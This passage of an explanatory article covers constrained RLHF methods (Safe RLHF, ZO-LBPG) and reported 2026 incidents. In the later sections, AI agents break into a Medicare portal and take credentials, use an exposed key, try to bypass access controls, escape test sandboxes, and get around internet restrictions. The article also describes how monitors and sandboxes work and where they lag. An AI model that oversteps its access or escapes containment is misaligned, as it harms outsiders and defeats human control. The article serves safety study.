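$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1\, c(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2\, c(y_2)\big).$$

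Here $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term rewards the model for ranking the two responses correctly. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. If $y_1$ is unsafe and $y_2$ is safe, respective costs of 3 and −2 give a total of about 0.18, while swapping them gives about 10.2.

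The language model is then trained to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The training objective includes a Lagrangian weight $\lambda$ on the cost and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward and cost models score only complete responses, so the language model receives no signal partway through a response that is becoming harmful.

The weight follows a slightly different rule from the one in the robot tests. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives it as

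$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a weight of 1 and an excess of 2, the new weight is about 1.22. Because the rule changes the logarithm, the weight can get very small but never reaches zero. The program also divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, as *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes, so a weight of 4 puts 80% of the emphasis on reducing harm.

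The delay that causes trouble for robots is still there, because the program estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs.

Averaging costs is also riskier here than in the robot tasks, where costs are never negative. A very safe response has a negative cost and can cancel out a harmful one. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero, and the policy would meet a limit of zero.

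An early test applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that costs fell on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. This result covers only the finished model. A fixed cost model scored the answers, so the result is weaker evidence of how people would have judged them.

### What the successors changed

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that replace the limit on average cost with something stricter or simpler. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, which guards against a policy that passes only because of a lucky sample. RAD (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, so safe responses less easily offset dangerous ones. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning instead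 of reinforcement learning.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty. Fixed penalties kept some simulated robots safe but left others unable to do their task, so the size of the penalty matters a lot. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and trades helpfulness against harm while the model is generating an answer, so the model doesn't explore at all.

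These changes mainly concern the final model's behavior. A developer could use most of them and still produce many unsafe policies during training.

### Keeping every policy inside the limit

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring every policy run during training to satisfy the limits on harm, including slightly altered copies used only to collect feedback. They call their method Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient (ZO-LBPG).

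It scores harmlessness instead of harm, so each limit is a minimum. The margin $m_i$ is how far the policy's average harmlessness of type $i$ lies above that minimum. ZO-LBPG maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_i \log m_i(\pi),$$

with $\eta$ as the strength of the barrier. This is the same kind of barrier as in CERL, the camera-based method described earlier, with one term for each limit.

The difference from a Lagrangian method is easiest to see in the direction of each update:

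$$\nabla J_r + \eta \sum_i \frac{\nabla m_i}{m_i}.$$

The quantity $\eta / m_i$ acts as the penalty weight. With $\eta = 0.1$, it is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5, 2 at 0.05, and 20 at 0.005. The weight therefore rises as the policy approaches the limit, whereas a Lagrangian weight rises after the policy has crossed it.

This only works if the program knows the margin, and in RLHF it has nothing but yes-or-no answers from people. Each round of training therefore goes as follows:

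1. The current policy writes a batch of responses, and evaluators judge whether each one is acceptable. The program estimates the margin from their answers and subtracts the possible error. If the estimate is 0.05 and the error could be 0.03, it uses 0.02, which raises the weight in the example from 2 to 5.
2. The program makes many copies of the policy, each with its parameters nudged in a different random direction. Evaluators compare each copy's response with the original and choose the more helpful and the more harmless one. Their choices show which directions are improvements.
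3. The program updates the policy, but limits the step so that no margin can lose more than half its value. If 0.2 is left, at least 0.1 will be left afterwards.

In the second step, each copy uses the same random seed as the original, so the two responses are identical until the nudge leads to a different token. This makes the comparison much less noisy.

Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, all of these policies stay within their limits if the first policy is safe and several technical conditions hold. The chance of failure adds up over the rounds, so keeping it at 3% over 300 rounds means each round's estimates can have at most a 0.01% chance of failing.

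### Eight parameters and 157 million judgements

The first test of ZO-LBPG used a made-up environment with six states, three actions and three limits on harm. The baseline was a primal-dual method, a Lagrangian approach that adjusts a penalty weight. About two thirds of the baseline's policies broke a limit at some point in training. None of ZO-LBPG's policies or their nudged copies broke one.

The second test used a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze them all and trained a small add-on with eight parameters. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, replaced human evaluators with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and added random noise to imitate human disagreement. Each method trained for 300 rounds with three random seeds.

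| Method | Final helpfulness | Policies over the limit in training | Smallest estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |

ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score by 0.35, from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method ended at 2.94. If both started from the same score, staying within the limit reduced ZO-LBPG's gain by more than a third compared with the primal-dual method's. A model trained for helpfulness alone reached a margin of about −0.9.

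Even the primal-dual policies that stayed within the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, above ZO-LBPG's final score, so part of the method's lead doesn't depend on breaking the limit. A developer who cares only about the finished model could pick one of those policies and lose little. ZO-LBPG's lower helpfulness is worth accepting only where the policies produced during training can themselves do harm.

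The test was also small in the way that matters most for this method. One of the two terms in the formula for the number of human judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters. A million times as many parameters, or eight million, would multiply that term by $10^{30}$. The formula is an upper bound, and far fewer judgements may be enough, but eight parameters are already expensive. With 1,024 responses to judge for safety, 512 pairs to compare in two respects, and 256 simulated evaluators for each question, a run with one limit on harm needs

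$$300 \times 256 \times (1{,}024 + 2 \times 512) \approx 157 \text{ million}$$

judgements. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 50 years without a break.

Limiting more kinds of harm also makes the proof harder to use. Chen and colleagues mention that a developer might want separate limits on toxicity, deception and privacy violations. The margin that the proof guarantees is at most $0.083\,\eta$ with one limit and at most about $0.00001\,\eta$ with three, so the program would have to measure margins even more finely to rely on it.

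The limit in ZO-LBPG also applies to the average over many prompts, so a policy with a positive margin may still write a harmful answer to some of them.

### When a mistake in training does no harm

Training a language model that only produces text is much like training a robot in a simulator, because mistakes waste computing time and do little else. If the model writes a convincing threat against a neighbour during training, the reward and cost models score it and the program updates the policy. The text stays on a server, so the neighbour never receives it.

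There are exceptions. Human evaluators may have to read disturbing material, and Chen and colleagues point out that developers may inspect or even deploy a policy before training has finished. Still, the general rule explains why a Lagrangian method can be good enough for a chatbot even when nearly half of the policies it produces break its limit.

Once the model's output includes commands that other software carries out, resetting the episode may not undo their effects. An agent that emails the threat has delivered it, and one that must free up disk space might delete the only copy of someone's photographs. An agent may also mistake a real web page, such as a hospital's, for part of an exercise.

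Running many copies of an agent at once adds to the danger. If an agent did something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 episodes, a training run of 10 million episodes would contain about 100 such actions. Physical robots rarely run long enough for a risk that small to show up.

Neither Safe RLHF nor ZO-LBPG addressed this case in its experiments, which used written responses.

### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

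On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. The model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them. It then discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own.

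OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's descriptions of when this happened differ slightly. In its first public statement, quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said the activity occurred during "an internal evaluation". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, it changed this to "internal training and evaluation". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, used the same words before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

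According to these accounts, the model was experimental, OpenAI did not plan to release it, and it ran without the full safeguards of the public products, so this was not ordinary use by a customer. The accounts don't establish whether the model was learning from that episode or taking a test. The incident is therefore clear evidence that a language-model agent can harm outsiders while still in development, but weaker evidence about exploration in the strict sense.

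The model could do this without being hostile. If its score depended on answering the question, a block on the website was just an obstacle to getting the answer. The agent in Road Runner was in a similar position when it found a way to die that its overseer had not learned to stop. In the Australian case, though, somebody had put up the obstacle deliberately, and a person watching would have recognised the next step as forbidden without a written rule.

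Nobody was watching closely enough. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, during a review that followed another incident, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

The same review found activity on three other Australian websites. Marles said at first that these interactions appeared entirely normal, but OpenAI later reported that its agents had used an exposed access key to query one of the sites, a Victorian health reporting system. It is unclear how much of the system's information was meant to be accessible. The agents had also tried and failed to bypass access controls at another, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

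### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI had begun to change its training environments before it told Australia about the breach. In July, its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

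The new rules require stronger sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) for any task that runs code written by a model. They also separate risky tasks from the internet so that breaking one barrier should not be enough to get out.

By October, OpenAI had removed live internet access during training for all of its frontier (most advanced) models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the decision to the series of incidents. The models now train in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", built from saved and indexed web pages. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the models still have web browsers, coding environments and other tools, but cannot use them to reach live websites. An agent may communicate only with approved agents.

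This is bounded exploration, one of the approaches from 2016. Inside the offline world, the agent can try anything, because even its worst action affects only copies that engineers can restore. Engineers don't have to list the harmful actions beforehand, which is a great advantage because the agent could take so many.

A sandbox's boundary is harder to trust than a quadcopter's height above the ground, though, because a sandbox is software, and software has flaws that a capable agent may find.

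IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in a training run got around the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service by exploiting a mistake in the network's configuration. This case, unlike the Medicare breach, clearly happened in training. OpenAI paused frontier training again and resumed it on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI used its most capable models to search the environment for weaknesses. They found previously unknown software flaws, including ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to isolate agents from real ones. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its barriers and contributed fixes to open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. It also made such searches part of the evidence it requires before frontier training can go ahead.

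TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that complete isolation is not yet feasible because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. It also reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Alarms and penalties

OpenAI also runs automated monitors when its more capable models use tools in training and evaluation. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the agent has done. The company estimates that monitoring increases the computing needed for these runs by roughly 20%.

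The agent can act without waiting for the monitors' approval, which a shield would not allow. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is quick compared with the two months it took to discover the Medicare breach, but an agent can delete a file or send a message in less than a second, so the sandbox has to prevent the first harmful action. The monitors can then stop an incident from growing and show engineers what to fix.

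The August announcement also describes changes to the training signal, including reward models that better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. These changes are closer to the penalties and learned costs used in the rest of the field. However, the announcement gives no cost budget and no count of violations before and after the change. Reports of single incidents aren't enough to calculate a violation rate, which also requires the number of episodes without a violation.

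Moving an agent from offline copies of websites to the live internet poses the same problem as moving a robot out of its simulator. A saved page doesn't change, and it may not respond to a failed login or a submitted form as the live site would. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most testing. But an agent trained only on copies will first use a real website after training, when its mistakes can affect other people.
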